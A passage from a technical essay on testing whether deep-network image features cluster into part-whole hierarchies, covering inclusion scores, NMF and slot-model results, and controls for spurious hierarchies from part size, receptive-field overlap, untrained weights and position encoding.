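UnSAM's merging rule would also be a poor test for a limb cluster because it joins only neighbouring patches. An arm and a leg on opposite sides of a torso can't merge until one of them has joined the torso, so in most poses "limbs" can never form a cluster, however similar their features are. The paper mentions the related problem that merging sometimes fails to connect separate pieces of the same object.

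Yu, Darrell and Wang (2025), in *UnSAMv2*, used the same approach to let users control SAM 2's level of detail. They merged patches from DINOv3, a newer transformer, and gave each mask a score from 0.1 for the smallest mask in an object's hierarchy to 1 for the largest. The score depends on the square root of the mask's area. If the smallest mask covers 100 pixels, the whole object 10,000 and an arm 1,600, the arm scores 0.4. They then trained parts of SAM 2 on 6,000 images to produce a mask from one click and a requested score.

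For a single click, the IoU with the annotated part improved considerably:

| Model | PASCAL-Part | PartImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| SAM 2 | 29.0% | 39.5% |
| UnSAMv2 | 51.5% | 57.1% |

The comparison somewhat favours UnSAMv2, because the researchers tried ten levels of detail and kept the best result, while SAM 2 offers three masks. With only three levels, UnSAMv2's average over five collections dropped from 73.1% to 66.7%, still well above SAM 2's 58.0%.

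Leaving out the merging stage gave a more useful result for the question of parts, lowering the average over the two part collections from 54.3% to 42.7%. The merged patches evidently contain a lot of information about parts that the object-finding stage misses. But the control depends on size, not merge height, so it can't show how well separated the clusters are. It gives the same score to a small part with very distinctive features and a small part that barely differs from its surroundings.

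### Letting the image decide when to split

Repeated k-means always splits a region further, even a patch of clear sky. In *Hierarchy-Agnostic Unsupervised Segmentation*, Rossetti and Pirri (2024) developed a top-down method that can leave a region whole. "Hierarchy-agnostic" means that the user doesn't have to specify how many levels the tree has or how many branches there are at each level.

The method treats the patches of an image as points in a graph and links every pair with a strength that depends on the cosine similarity of their features. It calculates the eigenvalues of the graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the points are linked. If the patches formed three groups with no links between them, exactly three eigenvalues would be zero. With weak links between the groups, those three would be small and the fourth noticeably larger. The method finds the largest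 jump between consecutive eigenvalues, uses the number of eigenvalues before it as the number of groups, k, and runs k-means on the corresponding eigenvectors.

The method then repeats the procedure inside each piece, up to ten levels deep. It stops when a piece is too small, when the eigenvalues indicate that its internal links are too strong to cut, or when a mathematical bound suggests that the split is unreliable. These rules make each split somewhat more informative than one from plain k-means, though Rossetti and Pirri set the thresholds by experiment.

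They also introduced two scores. The first is the average IoU between each annotated region and its best-matching segment in the tree. The second reduces each IoU if the segment has the wrong ancestors. Suppose an arm's annotated ancestors are "person" and "whole image". The matching segment keeps its full IoU if it lies under the segments for both, but only half if it lies under the whole image and outside the segment for the person.

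With features from DINOv2, also a transformer, the results on part collections were:

| Collection | Overlap only | Overlap and ancestors |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-Part | 39.5% | 38.8% |
| PartImageNet | 65.8% | 65.2% |
| PartImageNet, finer categories | 67.8% | 63.1% |

Rossetti and Pirri take the small difference between the columns as a sign that the method captures hierarchical relations. Some of the agreement is automatic, because any two segments in a tree are either nested or completely separate, and an arm's outline lies inside the person's. If one segment matches the arm and another matches the person with the arm included, they share pixels, so one has to contain the other. The ancestor check can still detect a tree that groups an arm with the wall behind it. But it doesn't test whether arms are grouped with legs, because PASCAL-Part lists arms, head and torso directly under the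 person, with no level for limbs.

The method had difficulty with small parts, and many of its worst results on PartImageNet came from failing to find them. The absolute scores are a little inflated because the evaluation matches each annotated region to the best segment in the whole tree and doesn't penalize unmatched segments.

The choice of network made a large difference. On the object masks of VOC 2012, the first score was 61.9% for a ResNet-50 trained with DINO, and 72.5% and 74.0% for two transformers trained the same way. A CNN's features may be harder to divide cleanly, but the training method matters at least as much, since a plain transformer that was probably trained with labels scored only 60.8%. The comparison may also have put the CNN at a disadvantage, because every network had to produce a 60 by 60 grid. A ResNet-50 whose last layer shrinks the image 32-fold would need an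 image 1,920 pixels wide to do this, much larger than its training images.

Rossetti and Pirri, like Dai and the UnSAM teams, build a separate tree for each image. These trees don't show whether a limb cluster holds together across photographs, and none of the part annotations they use give credit for finding one. *Learning Hierarchical Image Segmentation For Recognition and By Recognition* (2022) uses more suitable labels, scoring segments of people against 14 fine body labels, 4 coarse ones and a single label for the whole person. Its model, CAST, did better on them than an earlier method called HSG, but CAST groups segments step by step by design, so its nesting is again built in. The same labels could be used to score a tree built from an ordinary classifier's features, including the level between the arm and the body.

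## Measuring whether fine clusters lie inside coarse ones

DFF fits each k separately, so its clusters don't have to nest, and it is worth measuring whether they do. *The Price of Hierarchical Clustering* (Arutyunova and Röglin, 2022) points out that even the best clusterings of the same data for different k generally don't form a hierarchy. For some data sets, any nested sequence of clusterings has some k at which the largest distance between two points in the same cluster is almost 5.83 times the smallest achievable for that k. *The Art of Being Difficult* (2026) makes the same point about k-median, a relative of k-means.

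Clusters can also nest when the clustering method does not require it. *Round-Trip KNN Clustering* (2026) groups points at a series of increasingly coarse scales. In every full sequence it reports, each cluster lay entirely inside a single cluster at the next scale. A proof guarantees this for only one version of the method.

### The inclusion score

To compare two fits, a researcher first assigns every position in the photographs to one cluster in each fit. One simple rule is to choose the factor with the largest coefficient, once the factors have equal length. Brunet, Tamayo and colleagues (2004) used this rule to sort tumour samples in *Metagenes and molecular pattern discovery using matrix factorization*. Unlike the fixed-size masks of the 2018 scoring, it allows a small arm cluster to lie inside a larger limb cluster.

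The inclusion score of a fine cluster F in a coarse cluster C is the share of F's positions that also belong to C:

I(F, C) = |F ∩ C| / |F|

The best parent of F is the coarse cluster with the highest score. *Clustering trees* (Zappia and Oshlack, 2018) uses the same ratio, under the name "in-proportion", to link the clusters found at one k to those at the next.

Suppose a fit with k = 3 divides 1,000 positions from photographs of gymnasts into 300 for the torso, 300 for limbs and 400 for background. A separate fit with k = 4 might then give these invented counts:

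| Fine cluster | From torso | From limbs | From background | Inclusion in best parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torso | 280 | 6 | 4 | 0.97 |
| Arms | 8 | 130 | 2 | 0.93 |
| Legs | 4 | 152 | 4 | 0.95 |
| Background | 8 | 12 | 390 | 0.95 |

These clusters nest almost completely, and the average score is 0.95. A different fit might instead group the arms with the shoulders and chest:

| Fine cluster | From torso | From limbs | From background | Inclusion in best parent |
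|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torso | 205 | 10 | 5 | 0.93 |
| Arms and upper torso | 85 | 110 | 5 | 0.55 |
| Legs | 4 | 162 | 4 | 0.95 |
| Background | 6 | 18 | 386 | 0.94 |

The second cluster spans both torso and limbs, so the arms have no clear parent. But the average only falls to 0.84, because the other three clusters fit well. The average is a useful summary, but a researcher also needs to report each cluster's score, or at least the lowest.

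The scores also need a baseline. The limb cluster covers 30% of all positions, so positions drawn at random would have an inclusion of about 0.30 in it. If p is the parent's share of all positions, the adjusted score (I − p)/(1 − p) is 0 for a random draw and 1 for complete containment. The arms in the first table get 0.90, and the mixed cluster in the second gets 0.36. When the parent is the single cluster at k = 1, p is 1 and the adjusted score is undefined. This is appropriate because any clusters would lie inside one that contains every position.

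A cluster can have high inclusion without having divided. The torso cluster scores 0.97 in the first table mainly because it is almost the same cluster in both fits. The Jaccard index, which *Round-Trip KNN Clustering* lists alongside the inclusion ratio, helps to distinguish a subdivision from a nearly unchanged cluster. It divides the overlap by the number of positions that belong to either cluster. The torso scores 0.90 on this index, while the arms score 0.42 and the legs 0.49, so only the arms and legs are subdivisions of larger clusters.

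Small failures can add up over several levels. Suppose 90 of 100 arm positions lie in a limb cluster of 200, and 180 of those 200 lie in the body cluster. Both scores are 0.9. If the 20 limb positions outside the body cluster are all arm positions, and the 10 arm positions outside the limb cluster are also outside the body cluster, only 70 of the 100 arm positions are in the body cluster. Measuring the inclusion of arms in the body directly is therefore better than inferring it from the two scores.

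When the positions have labels at two levels, a researcher can also compare the clusters with the labelled hierarchy. *NEST* (2026) matches clusters to labels separately at each level, then counts the share of points whose matched fine label belongs under their matched coarse label. This share shows how well the clusters agree with the labelled hierarchy, whereas the inclusion score shows only how well the fine clusters fit inside the coarse ones.

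### Leukaemia samples, irises and pure noise

Separate NMF fits can come very close to nesting. Brunet and colleagues applied NMF to gene activity in 38 bone marrow samples from patients with two kinds of leukaemia, known as AML and ALL. ALL has two subtypes, B-cell and T-cell. They ran NMF from 50 random starts for each k and combined the runs by recording how often each pair of samples landed in the same cluster. The resulting clusters were:

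| k | Clusters |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25 ALL; 11 AML and 2 ALL |
| 3 | 17 B-cell; 8 T-cell and 1 B-cell; 11 AML and 1 B-cell |
| 4 | 11 B-cell; 7 B-cell and 1 AML; 8 T-cell and 1 B-cell; 10 AML |

These counts imply that at least one sample lies outside its cluster's best parent in the first step and at least two do in the second, so at most 97% and 95% of the samples, respectively, are where a perfect hierarchy would put them. The NMF clusters mostly followed the known subtypes, although the method did not require them to. The fourth cluster nested well and recurred from run to run, but Brunet and colleagues could not say what it meant biologically.

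They also tried a self-organising map, another clustering method that depends on its starting values. With two clusters, roughly 70% of the runs separated ALL from AML and the other 30% separated B-cell ALL from everything else, so a researcher who ran the method once would see only one of these divisions. Both are reasonable, but as the first split in a tree, one groups the T-cell samples with B-cell ALL and the other groups them with AML.

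Zappia and Oshlack ran k-means with k from 1 to 8 on artificial data, including two datasets without separate groups, uniform noise and a single round cluster in 100 dimensions. In those two datasets, new clusters drew their points from several earlier ones, and many points switched branches as k increased. In data with several real clusters, clear branches appeared and low inclusion scores were mostly confined to parts of the tree. Measurements of 150 irises from three species gave a similar result. One of the two clusters at k = 2 split cleanly at k = 3, but clusters at k = 4 and 5 came from more than one parent. So the inclusion score can be low, as it must for some data if it is to be a useful test, and it tends to be low where k exceeds the number of real groups.

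### How little a small tree proves

Suppose arms, legs and torsos form three clusters that are all equally far apart. A fit with k = 3 separates them, and a fit with k = 2 must merge two of them. Whichever two it merges, the three fine clusters nest perfectly inside the two coarse ones. There are three possible pairs, so arms and legs would merge by chance one time in three.

Deeper trees are harder to get by accident:

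| Fine clusters (leaves) | Possible binary trees | Chance that random groupings nest at every k |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 100% |
| 4 | 15 | 43% |
| 5 | 105 | 4.8% |
| 6 | 945 | 0.1% |

The number of trees for n leaves is 1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2n − 3). The last column assumes that each fit keeps the leaves intact but groups them at random, independently of the other fits. Four leaves can form three groups in 6 ways and two groups in 7 ways, and 18 of the 42 combinations nest. Real fits share the same data, so they will nest more often than random groupings even without a hierarchy. The percentages therefore can't serve as significance levels, but they show how quickly the test becomes more demanding.

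The gymnast's tree is among the easier cases in this table. At k = 4 it has four leaves, one of which is the balance beam. The other three leaves form three possible pairs, and the evidence for a limb cluster is that one of those pairs merged first in one set of photographs. More leaves would help, such as separate clusters for hands, forearms, feet and thighs, if each had a reliable label.

The other source of evidence is repeating the test on independent image sets. If all three pairs were equally likely to merge first, arms and legs would do so in at least seven of ten sets only 2% of the time, and in five out of five only 0.4% of the time. Researchers have to predict which pair will merge first before they see the results, because some pair will always be the most frequent. The sets also need to show different people and places, otherwise they amount to one large set. Even then, repetition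 only rules out luck. If arms and legs merge because both are narrow, they will do so in every set.

### Slots and their nearest parents

*A Hyperbolic Perspective on Hierarchical Structure in Object-Centric Scene Representations* (Madan, Pujol Vidal and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test on models that divide an image into slots, which are vectors that each represent one region. The model starts with a fixed number of random vectors, which compete for the image's patches over several rounds. By the end, each vector summarises its own patches, and a mask shows which patches each slot represents. Researchers often describe this process as a soft version of k-means (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026, *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies*), so the number of slots plays much the same role as k.

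Madan and colleagues took three trained slot models that use features from DINOv2, and ran each with 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 slots without retraining. For every fine slot, they calculated the inclusion of its mask in each coarse mask and took the highest as its parent. They then checked whether the parent was also the nearest coarse slot in representation space. For the two video models, using the angle between vectors as the distance, it was the nearest this often:

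| Number of slots | Chance | SlotContrast | VideoSAUR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | 33% | 77.2% | 91.5% |
| 5 to 7 | 20% | 79.7% | 93.2% |
| 7 to 11 | 14% | 72.4% | 88.6% |
| 11 to 13 | 9% | 70.5% | 88.1% |

All these rates are far above chance, so slots that overlap in the image usually have similar vectors. But some of this similarity would be expected even if the features had no hierarchy, because a fine slot and its parent summarise many of the same patches. A fairer comparison than chance is a coarse region that overlaps the fine slot just as much but ignores object boundaries. The result also applies only within single images.

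Another problem is that Madan and colleagues left out fine slots with an inclusion above 0.95, on the grounds that they were nearly identical to their parents. This rule discards the clearest examples of nesting along with the slots that never divided, because a small region can lie completely inside a large one without resembling it. An arm wholly inside a limb region, for example, has an inclusion of 1. A threshold on the Jaccard index would have removed only the slots that never divided.

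The hit rates also don't show that the slots correspond to parts. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues built two slot models with explicit object and part levels and tested them on PACO's annotated parts. When a model found a part and a matching parent object, it linked them correctly 96% to 98% of the time. But the two models located only 2.2% and 1.7% of the parts at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and the linking accuracy was calculated on fewer than 1% of the parts. A high nesting score should therefore be reported with the share of parts for which the method found any cluster.

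### Tree-likeness and curved space

Madan and colleagues also mapped the slot vectors into hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of branches grows in a tree. This hardly changed how often the nearest coarse slot was the parent. The mildest curvature raised the rate by at most 0.6 percentage points, and the strongest lowered it by up to 3.1 points.

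They used Gromov hyperbolicity to measure how tree-like the slots were. *Hyperbolicity, slimness, and minsize, on average* (Gilbert and Yim, 2024) defines it using sets of four points. Four points can be split into two pairs in three ways, and adding the distances within the two pairs gives one sum for each split. The score for the four points is half the difference between the largest sum and the second largest. If the distances come from a tree, the two largest sums are equal, so the score is 0.

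If an arm and a leg are 2 units apart, a torso is 4 units from both, and a mat is 9 units from all three, the three sums are 11, 13 and 13, so the score is 0. The corners of a square with sides of 1 give sums of 2, 2 and 2.83, and a score of 0.41. The usual score for a whole data set is the highest score over all sets of four points. Doubling that score and dividing by the largest distance in the data set puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, on which the square gets 0.59.

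Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Image Embeddings*, measured 0 for a random tree on this scale and 0.97 for points on a sphere. For VGG-19's vectors for whole images, they measured between 0.17 and 0.23 on four collections of photographs, and interpreted these values as strongly hyperbolic. *Manify* (2025), a software library, repeated the measurement on two of the collections and got 0.21 and 0.22, close to the original 0.23 and 0.22. Because each vector describes a whole image, any tree the vectors form is more likely to be made up of kinds of object than of parts.

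A low score can also come from data without any hierarchy. Gilbert and Yim show that for random points from a bell-shaped distribution, the score of a typical set of four points approaches 0 as the number of dimensions grows, because the distances all become nearly equal and so do the three sums. Researchers therefore need to compare the score with that of unstructured points in the same number of dimensions. *Computational Tools for Evaluating Phylogenetic and Hierarchical Clustering Trees* (2010) did this kind of calibration by simulating both uniformly scattered points and points generated from known trees.

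For SlotContrast, the score moved towards 0 as Madan and colleagues increased the curvature. They used the same slots each time and changed only the space and its distances. They acknowledge that strongly curved spaces are inherently more tree-like, so the trend may partly reflect the space they chose, and they call the evidence preliminary. The score in ordinary space, which is more relevant to the 2018 claim, was the highest of those they compared.

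Madan and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that the coarse slots lay furthest from the centre, whereas hyperbolic models usually aim to place general concepts near the centre and specific ones further out. They suggest that broad scene context needs more room. But the original vectors already had this order. In SPOT, the image model, their average length fell from 5.67 with 3 slots to 5.02 with 13, and the hyperbolic space only exaggerated the difference.

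A difference between levels also doesn't identify which coarse slot each fine slot belongs to. If every coarse slot had length 5.7 and every fine slot 5.0, each fine slot would be shorter than its parent, but also shorter than every other coarse slot. Kim, Kim and Jang (2026), in *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?*, controlled for this by shuffling which parents are paired with which children. In seven released hyperbolic models of images and text, they detected no depth order specific to the true pairs. Their test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 13.5 percentage points between the true and shuffled pairs, so it could have missed a smaller one.

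### A test for a convolutional network

A direct test of the 2018 claim could use these settings, all chosen before anyone looks at a tree:

| Choice | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | VGG-19's deepest convolutional layer; then ResNet-50's second-last block | The first repeats the 2018 choice, and the second tests another design |
| Images | Ten sets of 100 photographs of people, with outlined body parts | The same merge has to recur across people, places and poses |
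| k | Every value from 2 to 8 | Trees with more leaves are harder to get by chance |
| Starting values | 50 random starts for each k | One run may reach an unusual solution |
| Held-out images | Half of each set | Both fits could adapt to quirks of the photographs they share |
| Interval | 95%, from resampling whole photographs | Positions in one photograph are not independent |

Cancer researchers already use similar procedures. Brunet and colleagues found that 20 to 100 runs were usually enough for their combined clusters to settle. *Whole transcriptome profiling of patient-derived xenograft models* ran NMF with k from 2 to 11, using 50 random starts on both the real data and a scrambled copy. After choosing k, it ran NMF on 200 slightly altered versions of the data.

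For each set of starting values, the researcher fits the factors on one half of the photographs, then holds them fixed and calculates only the coefficients for the other half. This second step is a convex problem, and its result doesn't depend on starting values. The researcher assigns each held-out position to the factor with the largest coefficient, picks each fine cluster's best parent on the first half, and calculates the inclusion score on the second. Picking and scoring on the same positions would inflate the scores, because the best parent is chosen for having the highest score.

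With 50 starts, there are 2,500 pairs of fits between one k and the next. Comparing fits that have the same k but different starts also helps. If the average inclusion between two fits with k = 4 is only 0.8, then 0.8 between k = 3 and k = 4 may reflect unstable fits as much as a lack of nesting. But if the average inclusion between fits with the same k is 0.98, the same 0.8 means that the finer clusters cut across the coarser ones.

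To test for a limb cluster, the researcher finds the smallest k that gives separate clusters for arms, legs and torsos, using the outlines to label the clusters. They then lower k until two of the three share a best parent. The prediction succeeds in that image set if those two are the arm and leg clusters. If all three join at the same step, the set doesn't support a limb cluster.

Here is an invented example of an informative result: "Arms and legs merged first in eight of ten sets. The adjusted inclusion of arms in the limb cluster was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 0.93." A set without a recognisable arm cluster should stay in the total and count as a failure. Otherwise the result could come from only the few sets where the method happened to find the right parts.

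The whole test needs 3,500 fits per layer, each on 50 photographs. At the speed Collins and colleagues reported, factorisation would take about three minutes per layer, though larger values of k may be slower.

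## How a hierarchy can appear where there is none

Data with no hierarchy can pass the test just described, with perfect inclusion scores and the same first merge in every set of photographs. Some causes lie in the clustering methods and others in how a CNN turns pixels into vectors, and researchers can run a control for each.

### Large torsos and small limbs

Suppose a layer has four channels. The first responds to anything human, and each of the others responds to a single part:

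| Part | Vector | Number of vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 100 |
| Leg | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 100 |
| Torso | (2, 0, 0, 1) | 400 |

Any two parts are 1.41 apart, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. Arms are no closer to legs than to torsos, so the limbs don't form a cluster. The parts differ only in size, with torsos filling four times as many positions as arms or legs.

DFF still reproduces the gymnast's sequence:

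| k | Best factors | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One for all three parts | 292 |
| 2 | One for arms and legs, one for torsos | 100 |
| 3 | One for each part | 0 |

With two factors for three parts, two parts have to share one. A factor halfway between arms and legs, (2, ½, ½, 0), has a squared error of ½ on each of the 200 limb vectors, or 100 in total. If arms shared a factor with torsos instead, the error would be about 153, because there are more torso vectors.

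Ward linkage has the same bias. It merges arms with legs at a height of 100, whereas merging either with torsos would give a height of 160. The limbs then join the torsos at 200, twice the height of the first merge, which makes the limb cluster look well separated. Average linkage puts both merges at the same height, 1.41.

Repeating the test on more photographs doesn't help, because torsos are larger than arms in most pictures of people, so the same false merge could come first in every set.

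Size could even explain the gymnast's untidy labels. If four parts are equally distant from one another, with 50 vectors for the head, 100 for the arms, 200 for the legs and 400 for the torso, Ward linkage merges the head with the arms, then adds the legs and finally the torso. Cutting that tree into three clusters gives "arm/head", "leg" and "torso", and cutting it into two gives "arm/leg/head" and "torso". Apart from the waist, these are the published labels for k = 3 and k = 2. The sizes in this example are invented, and DFF uses NMF instead of Ward linkage, but Collins and colleagues put their part annotations online, so anyone can check the real sizes.

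To control for size, a researcher can use part outlines to draw equal numbers of vectors from each part, and scale every vector to the same length. Length matters because NMF minimises squared error, so 100 torso vectors with doubled activations affect the factors as much as 400 ordinary ones. In flat data with 100 vectors of equal length per part, all three possible merges leave the same error, and the result depends on the random starting values. NMF would then group arms with legs in about a third of runs, so a much higher share would suggest that arms and legs are more alike than the other pairs.

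Size doesn't easily explain one of the 2018 results. If the vectors for the parts of the Taj Mahal were all equally far apart, the two smallest parts, presumably the towers and the dome, should merge first. DFF instead grouped the towers with the main building, even though the building, judging by its score, fills roughly 18% of the pixels or more. The towers' vectors are probably closer to the building's than to the dome's.

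### A component that every patch shares

In the flat data, the single factor at k = 1 has a coefficient of about 1.95 for arms and legs and 2.21 for torsos, so its heat map would cover the body almost evenly. The first channel causes this near-even coverage, and the average vector alone accounts for 90% of the total squared activation.

Real layers have a similar bias. After a ReLU, no activation is negative, so the values in a channel can't cancel out when averaged. The best single factor tends to lie close to the average vector and to cover a wide area, whether or not that area forms a cluster.

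The obvious control is to subtract the average vector first. PCA can handle the resulting negative numbers, but standard NMF can't. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, a 2024 analysis of CNN concepts, uses centred activations for PCA and non-negative ones for NMF, so switching between the two methods also changes whether the mean is removed. Convex-NMF, which *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (2024) applies to transformer activations, is another option for centred data.

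Subtracting the mean can create a false hierarchy of its own, however. These are the cosines for the flat data:

| | Arm and leg | Arm or leg, and torso |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After subtracting the mean of all 600 vectors | 0.14 | −0.76 |
| After subtracting the mean of equal samples | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The 400 torso vectors shift the mean towards the torso. Relative to this mean, the arm and leg vectors both point away from the torso, so arms and legs appear to belong together. The researcher therefore has to equalise the number of vectors per part before centring them.

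A component shared by all body patches and missing from the background could still be evidence for the hierarchy, because a body cluster should have one. Centring can test whether the component is specific to the body if the sample contains equal numbers of body and background vectors. If the first channel is 2 on the body and 0 elsewhere, the centred values are 1 and −1, and the body still stands out. If the channel is 2 everywhere, the centred values are all 0, and the single factor only reflected a general level of activation.

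### Overlapping patches

Neighbouring positions in a deep layer describe largely the same pixels. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width of a receptive field in a network with a single path from input to output:

width = 1 + the sum over all layers of (filter width − 1) × grid spacing

The grid spacing is the distance in image pixels between neighbouring positions in the layer's input. VGG-19's convolutions use filters three positions wide, so each adds two grid spacings. Each pooling layer combines blocks of two by two positions, which adds one spacing and doubles the spacing for the layers after it. Up to the last convolutional layer, this gives:

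| Layers | Grid spacing (pixels) | Added width (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1: two convolutions, then pooling | 1 | 4 + 1 |
| Block 2: two convolutions, then pooling | 2 | 8 + 2 |
| Block 3: four convolutions, then pooling | 4 | 32 + 4 |
| Block 4: four convolutions, then pooling | 8 | 64 + 8 |
| Block 5: four convolutions | 16 | 128 |

The additions come to 251, so the receptive field is 252 pixels wide. The same calculation for VGG-16, including its final pooling layer, gives 212 pixels, which matches the value Araujo and colleagues publish.

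Each position in the 14 by 14 grid has a receptive field 252 pixels wide, but the image is only 224 pixels wide. Neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart, so their fields overlap across 236 pixels. The fields of the four central positions each cover the whole image, and even those of opposite corners share a square of 44 by 44 pixels.

The effective overlap is smaller, because central pixels have more influence than peripheral ones. Luo and colleagues measured this difference in influence in a ResNet trained to segment street scenes. Its theoretical receptive field was 505 pixels wide, but the region with substantial influence was about 100 pixels across before training and 150 afterwards.

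Their formula for evenly weighted filters gives a rough estimate for VGG-19. If pooling also spreads influence evenly, the influence on each position follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 30 pixels. Two positions then have this much in common:

| Grid steps apart | Overlap of theoretical fields | Overlap of bell curves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 79% |
| 2 | 87% | 60% |
| 4 | 75% | 29% |
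| 8 | 49% | 4% |

Trained filters aren't evenly weighted, so it is better to measure the real curve. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) does this by adding up how strongly each pixel affects a chosen position across many images.

With so much overlap, clustering the vectors would produce a tree even for a picture of clouds. Neighbouring vectors merge first because they describe nearly the same pixels, then small regions merge into larger ones. In a photograph of a gymnast, the same process could join a hand to a forearm, the forearm to an upper arm and the arm to a torso. The result would look like a hierarchy of parts even if the layer encoded nothing about bodies. Trees built from one image at a time, such as Dai's, are especially prone to this error.

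Comparing vectors only across photographs ensures that the compared vectors share no pixels. When calculating the average distance between arm and leg vectors, for example, the researcher leaves out every pair from the same photograph. The photographs should also show different people in different places.

This doesn't remove the effect of shared surroundings. A patch near a shoulder usually includes some torso, so arm vectors from any two photographs may both partly encode the torso. Covering the rest of the body in grey and recomputing the arm vectors would show how much they depend on it, although the edges of the grey area also affect the activations. Varied poses also help, since an arm raised above the head has different surroundings from one held against the hip.

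Overlap is still a poor explanation for the limb cluster itself, because in most poses it would merge arms with torsos before legs.

### Masks inside masks

Replacing every feature vector with random numbers would not change a score based only on outlines, such as whether an arm's outline lies inside a body's. The same replacement is a quick way to check whether any proposed score depends on the features.

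Madan and colleagues used mask overlap to choose a parent for each slot, and they note that this rule conflates spatial containment with semantic relatedness. In a video of a child in a swimming pool, the rule assigned a piece of the background to the pool region because the two were close together.

DFF is less vulnerable because it ignores where the vectors come from, so whether its clusters nest depends on the vectors themselves. But a high inclusion score doesn't show that the distances are hierarchical. In the flat data, the arm cluster at k = 3 lies entirely inside the limb cluster at k = 2, which gives a perfect score of 1 even though arms are as close to torsos as to legs.

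Researchers should therefore also report the distances between parts, using hand-drawn outlines to decide which vectors belong to which part. Average distances between parts can mislead if one part varies more than the others. Torsos probably vary more than arms because clothing covers more of them. Suppose the torso vectors in the flat data scatter around their centre with an average squared deviation of 2, while arms and legs don't vary at all. The average squared distance between arms and torsos then rises from 2 to 4, while the distance between arms and legs stays at 2. Average linkage would now group arms and legs into a limb cluster, although the three centres are still equally far apart.

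A correction removes the effect of this scatter:

squared distance between centres = B − W₁/2 − W₂/2

B is the average squared distance between a vector from one part and a vector from the other. W₁ and W₂ are the average squared distances between two different vectors within each part. For arms and torsos in the example, the formula gives 4 − 0 − 4/2 = 2, the same as for arms and legs.

### Networks that have learned nothing

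Even without training, the architecture of CNNs and the content of photographs may produce part of the apparent hierarchy. Cao and Wu (2021), in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, tested how well networks with random weights locate whole objects. They summed the channels at each position of the last layer and marked positions above the image's average as the object. They counted the box around these positions as correct if its IoU with the annotated box was at least 0.5.

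They tested this on ImageNet and on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. The share of correct boxes, in per cent, was:

| Network | ImageNet | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|
| None (a box around the whole image) | 38.8 | 19.1 |
| VGG-19, random weights | 41.4 | 34.2 |
| ResNet-50, random weights | 48.2 | 41.8 |
| ResNet-50, random weights, arctan instead of ReLU | 36.6 | 18.1 |
| ResNet-50, trained | 51.9 | 44.8 |

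An untrained ResNet-50 did almost as well as a trained one. Untrained VGG-19, the design used for the gymnast, did only slightly better than the whole-image box on ImageNet but much better on birds. Cao and Wu suggest that backgrounds tend to have less texture than objects, and that ReLUs are more likely to set background activations to zero as depth increases. Accuracy dropped when they replaced the ReLUs with arctan and when they removed layers, which supports this explanation.

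At the top of the tree, where k = 1, DFF's single factor tends to resemble the average vector, so its heat map may be close to the sum of channels that Cao and Wu used. A "body" heat map could therefore appear there in a network that has never been trained.

Random features also contain some information about categories. According to *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018), a classifier trained on the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet with random weights reaches 12% accuracy on ImageNet, where guessing would give 0.1%. The paper attributes this to the convolutional structure and uses clusters of such features as the starting point for training.

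Neither study looked for body parts. No published study appears to have applied DFF to an untrained network and compared the factors with part outlines, so it is unclear how much of the gymnast's sequence would appear without training.

There is some evidence that the lower levels need training. Zhou and colleagues tracked an AlexNet scene classifier during training and found that object and part detectors began to emerge at about 10,000 iterations, or about 2.6 million images. But they looked for parts only in single channels, so they could have missed clusters that don't have a channel of their own.

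The control is to run the whole procedure on the same architecture with several sets of random weights, using the same photographs, layer and values of k. If the arms and legs merge first as often as they do in the trained network, training didn't produce the limb cluster. The comparison is imperfect because training also widened the effective receptive field in the ResNet that Luo and colleagues measured, so an untrained network may give clusters that are more local for reasons unrelated to parts.

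Finding clusters that are easy to name does not replace this control. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could produce features with similar interpretability scores whether the underlying transformer was trained or random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) restricted parts of the SAE itself to random values. These SAEs were almost as interpretable as fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 compared with 0.90.

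### Position in the picture

DFF discards the position of each vector, but the vector itself can still contain information about where it came from. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, froze two trained classifiers and joined up features from five depths of each. They then trained a single small convolutional layer on top to predict a fixed pattern, such as a gradient from left to right, whatever the photograph showed. The rank correlation between prediction and pattern, where 1 is perfect, was:

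| Pattern | From the image alone | From VGG-16 | From ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Top to bottom | 0.13 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Centre to edge | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

Most of the signal comes from zero padding, the border of zeros that convolutional layers add so that the grid doesn't shrink. When Islam and colleagues removed the padding from VGG-16, the left-to-right correlation fell to 0.38. Deeper layers contained more of the signal: the correlation was 0.66 for VGG-16's last block alone and 0.10 for its first. In a longer study, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), Islam, Kowal and colleagues conclude that padding drives the encoding of position and that networks can't encode position without it.

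These predictions used a three-by-three neighbourhood of positions, whereas clustering uses one vector at a time. When the added layer used only the features at a single position, the correlation was still 0.54 for left to right and 0.72 for centre to edge. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) likewise reports that CNNs encode position in the channels, which are the dimensions of feature space.

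The centre-to-edge signal could produce a false limb cluster. Photographers tend to put people in the middle of the frame, so the torso is often near the centre and the hands, feet and head are closer to the edges. Clusters based on distance from the centre would separate "torso/waist" from "arm/leg/head", as the gymnast's factors did at k = 2.

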